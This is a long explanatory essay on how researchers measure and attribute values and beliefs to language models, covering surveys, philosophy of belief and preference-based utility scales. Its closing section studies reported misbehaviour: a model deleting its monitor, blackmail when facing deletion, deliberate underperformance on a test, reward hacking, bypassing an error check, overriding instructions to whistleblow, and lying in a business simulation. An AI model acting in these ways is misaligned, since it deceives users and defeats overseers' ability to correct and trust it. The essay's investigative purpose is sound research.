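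The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, so its percentages don't apply to surveys of values, but the same habit could affect those surveys too. A model that answers 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable may be tolerant, or it may favour high numbers. Researchers can check whether it also gives a high number for the importance of God, which would count as traditional. The shorter survey that Lopez-Sola and colleagues used helps by mixing statements where agreement raises the score with reversed ones where agreement lowers it. But a tendency to agree would still lower the score on any scale with more reversed statements than regular ones.

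Models can also favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment with a balanced set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which an early Llama model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Lopez-Sola and colleagues shuffled the options every time in their longer survey to deal with this.

Didenko and colleagues' own test uses 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action, to place 20 models on the two axes of the cultural map. They kept the order of each pair of options fixed. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify, the more secular or more freedom-oriented option came second, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look progressive. They found no substantial effect of order in a pilot study, but they no longer have its sample size or results.

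The scenarios put the model in four roles, and the ranking of the models was more consistent across roles than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. In the middle of the table, some models moved by 14 or more places, and T-Lite went from 19th to 4th on one axis. The overall share of progressive choices was 57% when the model acted as someone's agent and 80% when it judged another person's behaviour. A tendency to choose the second option could contribute to a stable ranking, but it is unlikely to explain this difference between roles. A statement such as "this model makes progressive choices 80% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the role, even where the ranking is fairly stable.

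### Forced answers

Before recent reliability studies, researchers often gave chatbots the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic axis and a social one. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), Röttger and others showed in 2024 that multiple-choice formats and prompt phrasing strongly influence the results of such tests.

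A forced-choice question can produce a position that a free answer would not contain. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check from an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 answered six value questions in its own words, and five of the answers favoured neither side. If the model had been limited to two options, it would have had to choose one, and that choice would have counted as a value. Six answers are very few, and other researchers have found models relatively consistent across multiple-choice and open questions, so the size of the effect probably depends on the model and the topic.

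The format also matters when the answer is just a number. Libovický gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models, varying whether the model gave a number immediately or wrote its reasoning first, and whether the software always took the most likely token or sampled repeatedly. The table shows the average squared difference between Mistral's answers and those of people in the United States, after converting every answer to a scale from 0 to 1.

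| | Number only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.041 | 0.022 |

For comparison, the distance between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and the largest distance between any two countries studied is 0.069, between Germany and Iran. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another. With reasoning and no sampling, it was more than twice as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians. On a ten-point question, the typical gap between Mistral and Americans was about 1.3 points with sampling and 3.9 without it.

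Averaging explains part of this. Averages over many people or many samples tend to lie towards the middle of a scale, while a single most likely answer can be at either end. Mistral need not have had different values in the two conditions. But a researcher who tried only one condition could have reported that the model shares American values or that it is alien to them, depending on which condition they chose.

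### Refusals

Some models refuse to answer certain questions, as Llama 3.1 8B did with Nguyen and Ahmad's questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. Answers on these topics account for much of the separation between cultures on the map, but these are also the topics that safety training is most likely to make a model avoid. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded the refusals because counting them as unvarying answers would have made the model look perfectly reliable.

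Filling in missing answers is risky. Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT, an Arabic-oriented model, the middle value for national pride, which placed it near East Asia and Eastern Europe. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also backfire. AceGPT sometimes refused the survey's own question about how important God is, so they at first asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

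Repeated attempts can also hide a model's reluctance to answer. In their longer survey, Lopez-Sola and colleagues discarded any reply that their software couldn't read as a choice and asked again, allowing up to eight attempts. Suppose a model gives a usable answer only 20% of the time and otherwise writes that it has no settled view. The chance of at least one usable answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The final data would then contain a position in most runs, even though the model usually declined to give one. The researchers report that calls ran out of attempts in only three conditions, but that doesn't show how many recorded answers came on the first attempt.

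Whether a model refuses to answer a questionnaire can depend on the preceding conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions when there was no prior conversation. After a long conversation with a copy of itself, it declined all 42, and in one reply it objected to taking definite stances on contested questions. Neither response obviously reflects the model's worldview better. If the conversation made the model write more cautiously about everything, the refusals are as much a product of context as the answers were.

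### Validity borrowed from people

Even perfectly stable answers might not measure what the questionnaire was designed to measure. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability, the consistency of the results, from validity, whether a test measures what it is meant to. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Psychologists establish a test's validity for people by checking, for example, whether scores predict performance at work. That evidence doesn't automatically apply to a language model that takes the same test.

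Ye and colleagues call the underlying issue construct equivalence, meaning whether a trait or value is the same thing in a model as in a person. For example, one statement on the "alive" scale is that events often feel as if they are happening to help the respondent. A person who disagrees may feel alone in an indifferent universe, whereas a chatbot may disagree because post-training taught it not to claim feelings, or because it has no life for events to help with. The low "alive" scores reflect a real difference in how models and people answer, but calling the scores bleak assumes that the statements mean the same thing for both.

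A model may also reproduce answers from its training data if that data included the questionnaire and discussions of it. Didenko and colleagues wrote new scenarios partly to avoid this, but nobody has given those scenarios to people, so there is no human average to compare the models with.

A worldview should also link a person's or model's answers to different questions. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger part in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured such links and compared their pattern in models and in populations. The distance between any two countries' patterns was 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's pattern was 1.62 from the American one, even in the condition where its average answers were closest to those of Americans. Its answers to individual questions resembled theirs, but the links between its answers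 were different. The comparison is inexact because the links were measured across different people in the human data and across repeated runs in the model's data.

Another test of validity is whether the values a model states on a questionnaire also appear when it writes freely. Didenko and colleagues cite a study called STONIC, which compared open models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with the values in their written responses to everyday situations. Within the same model, the median correlation between the two rankings of values was 0.04. Noise in both measures pulls the correlation towards zero, and the median comes from only 14 comparisons. Still, the questionnaire answers would have predicted the values in a model's written responses little better than guessing.

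## When a value or belief can be attributed to a model

A model rates honesty 10 out of 10 in a survey, however the question is worded. A phone shop uses the model as its sales assistant. The system prompt contains an instruction to close sales and a data sheet that lists one phone's battery life as six hours. When 100 customers ask whether that phone will last a full working day, the model tells 70 of them that the phone is built for all-day use. With the same data sheet but no instruction to sell, the model misleads only 2 in 100.

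This case is invented, but models have done similar things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Whether the phone shop's model values honesty depends partly on how it behaves elsewhere and partly on what counts as having a value or a belief.

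### Predictions and patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. He called the third approach the intentional stance. On his view, if the intentional stance captures a pattern in the thing's behaviour, the thing has those beliefs and desires, however it works internally.

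In the phone case, "it values honesty" predicts a straight answer every time, which is correct for 30 of the sales conversations and 98 of the others, or 64% overall. "It values honesty unless it has to sell" predicts 70 and 98 correctly, or 84%. But "it follows the system prompt" also scores 84%, without referring to values. To separate these two explanations, a researcher needs a case where they predict different answers. For example, a library's system prompt could include a notice that the building closes at six, but instruct the model to tell visitors that it closes at five. If the model says five, obedience is the better explanation. If it says six, attributing honesty to the model helps predict its answers.

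In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is just to tend to act, feel and think in certain ways across many situations, and Schwitzgebel thinks believing something is the same kind of thing. Because the full pattern includes conscious experience, Schwitzgebel proposes a separate term for machines, "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, relies on it when answering other questions it bears on, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing so until new evidence comes up.

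In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, and in the same reply gave the atomic number 27 first to iron and then to cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that models of that time had beliefs* about widely known facts such as the capital of France, but probably not about this. Those models are now out of date, but the approach of assessing one belief at a time still applies.

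When applied to values, this account makes the phone example hard to classify. Dispositions hold only when nothing unusual interferes, so an honest person can play a liar on stage without becoming less honest. If the customers were actors in a staff training exercise, the sales instruction might excuse the 70 misleading replies in the same way. Real customers rely on the answers, so the replies count against calling the model honest. Schwitzgebel accepts that many cases lie in between, and recommends asking whether an attribution is good enough for the purpose. A school that uses the model without sales instructions could reasonably call it honest about product details, but the shop's customers could not.

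Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief, whether or not it really has it. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that interpretivists define belief itself this way, and that Chalmers offers the definition only as a stipulation. The term lets researchers put off the argument about real minds, but it doesn't lower the standard of evidence. The 70 misleading replies make it as doubtful that the model "quasi-values" honesty as that it values honesty.

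### Looking for a belief inside the network

If the model had lost the information from the data sheet by the time it wrote "built for all-day use", the phrase would be a mistake and would reveal little about the model's honesty. We therefore need to know whether the model represented the battery life as six hours while writing it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions for calling something inside a network belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

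A representation is accurate if what researchers decode from it, for example with a probe, is mostly true on questions the model should know. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in a set of test sentences. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

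Coherence means that the decoded beliefs are consistent with each other. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "the battery lasts six hours" and 0.7 to "the battery does not last six hours", the beliefs are incoherent because the two probabilities should add up to 1. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning also shouldn't change its probability. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the right answers, but a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true.

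Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, so a probe developed on cities also works on batteries. There is some evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that separated true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, because researchers can't do much with a representation they have to find again for every topic.

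Use means that the representation affects the output in the way a belief would. In one illustration, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

If a representation of the six-hour battery life met all four conditions, the phone shop's model would have known, in a useful sense, that its answer was misleading. That wouldn't show what the model values. Herrmann and Levinstein note that accurate beliefs help a system that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to tell the truth.

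The researchers looked inside the network partly because there was so little model behaviour to study in 2024. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts to give them a reason to state their real confidence, but paying a model has no such effect. That is still true, but there is much more behaviour to study now that models run simulated businesses and carry out long tasks.

### The view that models only imitate

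Some scholars think it is a mistake to treat a model's words as expressing values or beliefs. In IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone describes a model's ethical language as a prediction of the most plausible continuation, with no moral reasoning behind it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. On that view, the 10 out of 10 for honesty isn't a statement about honesty.

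Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the objection fails to distinguish what training rewards from how a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and tracking the truth helped them reproduce. Training to predict text could similarly lead a network to track the truth, because doing so helps with prediction. The reply removes one reason to deny that models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do.

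Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common arguments against attributing minds to models. One is that models' behaviour is too fragile, and the other is that its causes can be explained without a mind. Both apply to the phone case, where a line in the prompt changed the behaviour and preference training could explain the survey answer. Neither argument is decisive, because people also behave differently at work and at home, and their values also have causes. Grzankowski and colleagues defend modest attributions of belief and desire, and urge more caution about consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider whether models' outputs are stable enough to be explained as pursuing goals, and reach only a tentative conclusion.

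The imitation view's prediction fits the phone case. If a model writes what a person in the given situation would probably write, it will praise honesty in a survey and talk up the phone's battery in a shop.

### Whose value it would be

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing chatbots as playing roles. In their example, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot that is supposed to have an object in mind. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model similarly maintains many possible characters, which the conversation narrows down.

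They also discuss a case much like the phone shop, in which someone prompts a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. If the same model would give the cars' true value when prompted to be helpful and knowledgeable, they think it makes sense to say that it is playing a deceptive character, though the model itself need not want to deceive.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, develop this idea into the persona selection model. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum post requires modeling the people in it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. They are wary of attributing beliefs and values to the network, but think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as we would to a character in a novel.

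Their best evidence comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws when users made ordinary coding requests, and in unrelated conversations the models began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. If training had taught only a coding habit, the wording of the request shouldn't have mattered so much. The difference makes sense if training changes what kind of character the network simulates, since someone who inserts flaws is probably malicious if they do it secretly, but probably not if they were asked to.

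One result doesn't fit this account well. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user promises it a dice problem, which the model usually prefers, if a coin lands heads, and the task of planning to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the network typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50% in tests of this kind. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text written in the user's voice.

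The account is also hard to refute, because it can explain odd behaviour as a bad performance. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying and failing to portray a character that is both knowledgeable and prone to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions. They may be right, but testing the account requires predictions made in advance.

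They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They describe the possibility of a "router", a simple mechanism that learns which character to produce. A network trained to keep users talking might switch between characters until one succeeds, so that the system pursues engagement although none of the characters wants it. In a shop, such a network could present a frank expert to one customer and a flatterer to the next, so the expert's honesty would be a poor guide to what the next customer would hear.

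Chalmers holds that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, the phone shop's 100 customers spoke to 100 quasi-agents, 30 of which were honest about the battery. A customer may care about only one of them, but the shop's owner has to think about all of them, so it is more useful for the owner to describe how the model tends to behave under the shop's system prompt.

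If the value belonged to the weights in general, it would have to persist across the characters that prompts can produce, and in the phone case it doesn't. It could still belong to the Assistant persona, if the sales prompt replaces the Assistant with a different character. Researchers could test this by telling the model that it is still the same helpful assistant but now has a sales target. If it misleads customers just as often, it becomes much less plausible that a different character was responsible.

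### From choices to a utility scale

Some researchers infer a model's values from choices instead of asking about the values directly. They have the model choose between two options at a time, over many pairs, and calculate the scores that best fit its choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing option i over option j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

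If a model chooses A over B 75% of the time, A's score is 1.10 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 75% of the time, A's score is 2.20 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that the model will choose A over C 90% of the time. Researchers can check this prediction. If the model usually chose C over A, its choices would be circular and no single scale would fit them.

Mazeika and others used a related formula in 2025. They treated the value of each option as varying from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a spread σ:

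P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the probability of choosing i is 76%. Mazeika and others argued that models develop coherent value systems, and that these become more coherent as the models get larger.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (2026), by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, uses this approach to rank people, companies and countries by how much leading models favour them. The models include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. A typical question asks which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence. The model gives a brief reason and must then pick one. Software fits Bradley–Terry scores to the choices and converts them to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess:

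Elo = 1500 + 400 × score / ln(10)

An option that beats another 75% of the time is 191 points higher.

The dashboard's stated aim is to measure the models' own preferences rather than facts about the people or countries, but its questions don't fully separate the two. One question is which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing. A model could answer by estimating what most people would say or by summarising what it has read about each person's record. The system prompt was always "You are a helpful assistant", so the rankings also don't show what the same models would favour in another role.

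A single scale can fit a model's choices well and still leave something out. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predicted a model's choices better than one. The meaning of a high score also depends on the question. In one of that study's tests, models chose which person to sacrifice in a moral dilemma, and the software recorded the chosen person as the "winner", so a higher score meant that models were more likely to sacrifice that person.

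### How indifference can become a ranking

A model could have no preference between countries and always pick the first one listed. If researchers present each pair once, in alphabetical order, it will choose Albania over Brazil and Canada, and Brazil over Canada. The resulting ranking is perfectly consistent and predicts new choices perfectly, but it reflects only alphabetical order.

Asking about each pair in both orders exposes this, because every country then wins once and loses once against every other. The Center for AI Safety does this. Researchers can also estimate the effect of order by adding a number b to the formula:

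P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_first − s_second + b))

If being listed first adds b = 1 to an option's score, a model that is otherwise indifferent picks the first option 73% of the time. If one option's score is 3 points higher before this addition, the model picks it 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second. Order therefore matters most when the options are close in value, a pattern that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found in its experiments. A useful check, from *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), is to compare the fitted preferences with a model that predicts choices from order alone.

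Random choices can look like preferences even when each pair is presented in both orders. The dashboard's models answered once in each order, so a model that picked at random would choose the same option both times for half of the pairs. Much of this noise averages out over many pairs. But if an option faces 100 others in both orders, randomness alone gives its rating a typical error of about 25 Elo points, so a small gap between options ranked next to each other means little. A large gap can also mislead, because at temperature 0 a model that leans 51 to 49 towards an option picks it every time, which looks the same as a strong preference.

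The more direct remedy is to let the model decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested this on 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which shares its title with the study of self-explanations described earlier. When comparing pairs of values such as privacy and truthfulness, the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking one. Depending on the model, they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons, where a forced-choice test would have recorded a preference.

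The models may have given some of these neutral answers for reasons other than indifference. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, and a model may still have firm preferences in specific cases. Post-training may also have taught models to avoid taking sides. But if a model gives a neutral answer whenever that option is available, researchers shouldn't treat its forced choices as a ranking of its values without further evidence.

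### Stated values and what models do

Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether stated values predict choices. They ranked 16 values by how often each model preferred them in the abstract, and again by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When both tests forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2, which could easily arise by chance with only 16 values. When the abstract test allowed neutral answers and the ranking used only the definite ones, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The model's definite answers therefore predicted its forced choices fairly well.

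When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to around zero or below for many of them. So few definite choices remained that the ranking inferred from them was unreliable. The same model can therefore appear to follow or ignore its stated values, depending on which answers the researchers allow. Putting a model's stated ranking into the system prompt didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

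Choosing an option in a dilemma still isn't much of an action. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, May 2026) compared the values models stated with the advice they wrote to users. In each of 4,941 situations where someone asks for guidance, the model rated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The model then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning, and another model identified the values expressed in it.

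The match was better than chance but far from perfect. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random ratings score about 0.30, GPT-4o scored 0.45 without the reasoning steps and 0.42 with them. Reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by about 0.04, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.02. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, because values that appeared in the reasoning were often missing from the final advice. Rewriting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did.

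Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which treated a reply that didn't mention a value as neutral on it. A model that rated achievement as worth encouraging would count as departing from its stated values if it gave good advice about a difficult friendship without mentioning achievement. On average, GPT-4o's advice was about 3.4 steps away from its ratings, out of a possible 20. Neutral or missing stances on three or four of the ten values could produce that distance, even if no advice went against any of them. The experiment shows that value ratings are a weak guide to what advice will contain, but it is much weaker evidence that models act against their values.

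*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes that they rank highly. The study first fitted utility scales that predicted over 85% of new choices for every combination of model and subject. The models then wrote competition entries after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, and the study reports that the models didn't work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. This doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless, because a model might treat the sponsor as fictional or write as well as it can in every case. But a utility scale that predicts a model's choices well can't be assumed to describe what motivates its work.

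*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they picked, so their choices had consequences. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. Their choices are stronger evidence of what models will choose in such a setting than answers to hypothetical questions, although it isn't clear that doing an unwelcome task is bad for a model.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tried the system prompt "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" in their study of worldviews. It changed more of the models' answers than a prompt for an ordinary tax accountant did, especially on moral and social questions, and it lowered their ratings of how good and safe the world is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer under this prompt. Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose that a worldview lies deeper than a persona, but answers that change with a one-sentence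 prompt are not good evidence of a deeper layer.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers can avoid artificial questions by studying how people use a model. According to IBM Think, Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations in which Claude gave subjective answers, and identified 3,307 distinct values. These included practical values, such as clarity and professionalism, and ethical ones, such as honesty and preventing harm.

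Claude usually supported the values users expressed and often repeated their language. If a user wrote about authenticity, for example, Claude was likely to mention it too. This is poor evidence that Claude values authenticity, because the user's message alone may have caused the mention. A counterfactual test would be to remove the word from the message and check whether Claude still mentions authenticity. Mirroring may itself be a stable tendency, and users who want an independent opinion should know about it.

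In about 3% of the conversations, Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted, mostly when the request broke Anthropic's usage policies. When it resisted, it often appealed to honesty, integrity or the prevention of harm. These cases are better evidence of Claude's tendencies because the user's wording encouraged the opposite response. They still don't show what Claude would do in a shop, where a slightly misleading answer might help the operator without breaking an obvious rule.

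Counting values in text can also be difficult. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, note that the Anthropic study used Claude itself to identify the values. They used a smaller model to do the same and asked people to check its labels. People confirmed 99% of the labels for violence but only 38% of those for empathy. Arora, Schluter and colleagues think this is because people expect every chatbot to sound empathetic and notice empathy only when a reply is unusually empathetic. A count based on human judgment could therefore miss the most common traits.

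The same study defines AI values as behavioural traits that show in a model's text, and assumes no agency or human-like belief. Training open models to express one value also made them express related and sometimes contrasting values more often. Training on any of the 15 values made the models more validating and sycophantic. A developer who trained a model for honesty and then saw more flattery would have to decide which of the two to call the model's value.

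### A tendency with its conditions attached

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a model's values as a hidden and stable structure of preferences. They conclude that such a structure exists from 150,000 survey queries to each of 106 models, arguing that individual answers vary around a stable centre. To introduce the idea, they had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict which emoji went with a tweet, and found that the models often repeated the same wrong answer. This shows a persistent bias, but a persistent bias is not enough to establish a value, since a model can regularly miscount letters without having values about spelling.

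Survey answers that cluster around a stable position are good evidence of how a model will answer similar surveys. To extend the attribution to sales or medical advice, researchers have to test the model in those settings, with the system prompt it will have and with cases where acting on the value requires giving something up. They also have to repeat the tests when the developer releases a new version, since post-training can change the behaviour.

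In the phone shop example, the evidence supports saying that this version of the model, given this sales prompt and data sheet, misled customers about battery life in 70 of 100 conversations, compared with 2 of 100 without the instruction to sell. Allowing for chance, the long-run rate with the sales prompt is probably between 60% and 78%. The shop's owner can act on this without deciding whether the model has values, and customers should check the data sheet for battery life.

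## How investigators judge a model's intent

The owner of the phone shop could change the sales prompt without knowing whether the model meant to mislead anyone. When a model does something more serious, the right response depends on why it did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post that accompanies the research paper *Model Incrimination* (2026), describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that blocks each deletion until a person approves it should be enough. If the model wanted to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

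### One act, several causes

The deletion looks the same whatever the reason for it, and at least five causes could produce it.

| Cause | How it could lead to the deletion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | The model took the monitor for leftover code | Label the file and require approval for deletions |
| Ambiguous instruction | The user asked it to remove everything the program didn't need | Reword the instruction |
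| Learned habit | Deleting troublesome code often worked in training | Fix the training tasks and retrain |
| Pursuit of reward | The monitor lowered the score the model expected to get | Change what the score measures |
| Unwanted goal | The model was trying to act unobserved | Restrict its access and recheck its other work |

A habit and the pursuit of reward are easy to confuse, because both come from what training rewarded. They should lead to different behavior when the scoring changes. If the company tells the model that it will now lose points for deleting the monitor, a model pursuing reward should stop, while one acting out of habit would probably continue.

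The post calls a harmful act a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent and acted anyway. The distinction therefore depends on what the model knew, a question that is hard to settle and may not always have an answer. The post warns that one part of a network could drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. It uses a model's "motivation" to mean only a simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour across many situations, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

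Innocent causes are common enough to take seriously. The post lists ten alarming acts for which researchers later found an innocent cause. In one, researchers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model made up other results. This looked like deception, but the model had taken the claims for text planted to hijack it, which it had been trained to ignore. In another case, from work by Hopman and others, Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and blackmailed people in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when the researchers removed a line telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

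The post's ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they can't show what share of alarming acts are innocent. An 18% blackmail rate is also still high. But *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that weak causal experiments and unclear concepts lead researchers to read too much into what models do. It proposes levels of evidence for such claims and a checklist for the people who make them.

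### Making the explanations disagree

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) call the investigation of such causes model forensics. They first read the model's written reasoning to find hypotheses. The reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, since a hypothesis only needs to be worth testing. They then change the prompt or the environment in a way that should affect the model's behaviour differently depending on which hypothesis is right. They can't look up the true motive, so they rely on agreement among several independent experiments.

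A small calculation shows why the experiments have to be independent. Say investigators think at first that there is a 10% chance that an act was deliberate, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then find three clues, each three times as likely if the act was deliberate as if it wasn't:

Odds = 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a 75% chance. But if all three clues come from the same passage of written reasoning and depend on that passage being faithful, together they may be worth little more than one. The odds are then about 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

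*Model Incrimination* applies the method in six simulated settings where models working as agents do something worrying. In one, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test. The test's documentation described what would happen to a model that scored too well, and R1 often read this as an instruction to underperform. The paper also covers reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. It concludes that leading models, but not weaker ones, do this strategically.

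In another setting, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to a code library and then save a small file to the project. The library was already full of errors, so the check blocked the file. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness.

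If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have taken the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate of workarounds did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If Kimi had instead believed it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have advised leaving them when the researchers presented the task as somebody else's, but it never did.

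The researchers also tested whether Kimi thought the user would object to what it was doing by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If Kimi had something to hide, it should have chosen the narrower review more often after a workaround than after honest work, but it didn't. The researchers are much less sure how to interpret this result. Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or known that it had done wrong but been unwilling to cover it up. They conclude that the laziness was real and that they found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but say they could easily be wrong about misalignment.

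Experiments can also test whether a model is pursuing a goal. If a model breaks a rule to achieve something, it should do so less often when breaking the rule wouldn't achieve it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied how effective the forbidden action would be and found that this made little difference. The researchers take this as some evidence that consequences weren't the main driver of the behaviour, and that the more striking details of the story in the prompt mattered more. But they don't know whether the models believed what the prompts implied about the action's effects.

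### The email to investors

An investigation by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues shows how much work it takes to explain a single kind of act. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email asking investors to fund a company based in Myanmar. The company's files included an internal legal review showing that its main client, a government security agency, was using its product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. Kimi could polish the email as instructed, refuse, or add the concerns to the email, which the researchers call whistleblowing. Kimi added the concerns in 65% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 never did.

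Kimi's reasoning mentioned ethics, the law, harm to investors, harm to the company, and the lack of human supervision. The researchers removed the parts of the set-up that raised these concerns, separately and in combination.

| Change to the set-up | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

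Removing only the legal material or only the investor-protection material lowered the rate by around 10 percentage points, and removing the concern for the company made almost no difference. Ethical content therefore had the largest effect of any single factor, although Kimi cited another reason more often.

Some causes had no clear effect until the researchers removed others. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After they removed several other factors, including the cue that the email was misleading, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. Someone who tested each factor once, on its own, would have concluded that the country was irrelevant. The same problem arises with the two notices about a shop's closing time.

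The researchers then kept the content the same and changed the recipient. Kimi raised the concerns in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If Kimi had simply been trying to expose abuse, it would have had good reason to tell the reporter and the regulator. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues infer that Kimi was responding to the recipient's financial stake in the company.

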